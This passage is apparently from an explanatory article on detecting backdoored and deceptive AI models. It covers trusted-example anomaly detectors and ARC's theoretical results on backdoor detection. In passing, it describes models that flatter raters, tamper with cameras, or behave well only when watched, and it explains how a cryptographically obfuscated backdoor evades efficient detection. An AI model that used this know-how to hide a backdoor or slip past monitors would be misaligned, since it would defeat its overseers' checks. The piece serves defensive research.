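A large laboratory could pay people to check enough answers, so the number of trusted examples is not the main difficulty. At the ratio of examples to activations that Keenan and colleagues used for their Mahalanobis detector, a model of width 16,384 would need about 31,000 trusted examples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, keeping the lowest variance estimate above one half would take about 190,000. Johnston and colleagues had too few examples for some of their scores, so they restricted the calculation to the directions in which the trusted data varied. This needs fewer examples but misses any anomaly outside those directions.

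But checking an answer doesn't establish why the model gave it. Johnston and colleagues point out that models learn to flatter during fine-tuning, possibly because flattery influences raters without their noticing. The same raters would also approve flattering answers for the trusted set. The detector would then count pleasing the reader as one of the model's usual reasons, and wouldn't flag an answer that misled someone for that reason on a question nobody could check.

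Easy questions can reduce this risk, because reasons other than the truth are less likely to affect the answer. But they can differ from hard questions in ways that affect the detector. In the population task, the right answer under Alice's names was "true" for every easy question in one part of the data and for none of the hard test questions. On a frontier model, the hard questions might include whether a new drug is safe or whether a long program contains a flaw, and it isn't obvious which easy questions would make the model use the same reasoning.

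A developer could instead argue from the circumstances. If the SmartVault's AI can't reach the cameras in some training situations, tampering can't explain why the diamond appears safe in them, even if the AI wanted to tamper. Such situations are probably the most promising source of trusted examples for tampering, because people only have to understand the situation and not the model. But if a model behaves well because it expects to be watched, the lack of an opportunity to misbehave is part of the reason for its good behavior.

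Developers may also trust an early version of a model that was too weak to plan a deception. But the finished model has different weights, so the early version's activations don't define normal processing for it. Developers would need a way to extend their trust from the early version to the finished one, which ARC hopes to do by updating an explanation at every training step.

The influence method needs far fewer examples, but the 313 trusted prompts in the language tests came from the same collection as the clean test prompts. A set that small could hardly cover the requests that users make of a frontier model, which range from tax advice to protein design.

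### What ARC proved about backdoor detection

Even with good trusted data, there may be limits on what any fast detector can do. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies these limits through a game about functions that output 0 or 1. An attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class *F*. A trigger *x*\* is then drawn at random from the distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. This function must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

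The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original and the other the backdoored version.

When the defender has unlimited time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of *F*. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

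max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. So detection is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*). The winning strategy trains several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers. Most samples contain no input on which the backdoor matters, so the new functions tend to agree with the original. If a majority of them disagree with the suspect function on the given input, the defender reports a backdoor.

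A defender with limited time can use the same strategy whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in *F* from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can protect all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, changes the function's output on the trigger, and scrambles the resulting circuit. An efficient defender then does at most negligibly better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the trigger.

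Small decision trees with uniformly random inputs have a very fast defence that needs no examples. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender checks how many bits the tree read. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more, so a trigger that changes the answer on very few inputs usually has to lead to an exceptionally deep leaf. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it depends on how the function reached its answer on the given input.

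They also show that a similar check can fail on logical formulas. In one example, a backdoored formula differs from the original on only one input out of 2ⁿ, yet every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that checked one gate at a time would find nothing unusual. The backdoor becomes visible when the formula is rewritten so that one part is almost never active. A detector for neural networks could fail in the same way if it checked each part separately.

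ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns against applying either main result directly to ordinary training. In the analogy, *f* is a model that cooperates everywhere, *f*\* is one that only appears to, and the trigger is a situation in which *f*\* stops cooperating. Training would probably have removed any difference frequent enough to make ε large, so the requirement that ε be small looks easy to meet. But the situations in which a deceptive model stops cooperating would not be random, and retraining might produce models with the same deception, in which case the defence by voting could fail even though the theorem is correct.

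The impossibility result doesn't carry over directly either, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction. The theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors in trained networks are undetectable. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can work on every network, however it was built. A successful detector has to rely on something particular to trained networks, or on more information than the finished weights.

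ARC thinks the training process might provide that information. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the secret key could easily find the trigger, and a record of training might similarly help with a network that is hard to interpret. A laboratory can keep such a record for its own models, but this isn't possible for a defender who receives only the finished weights.
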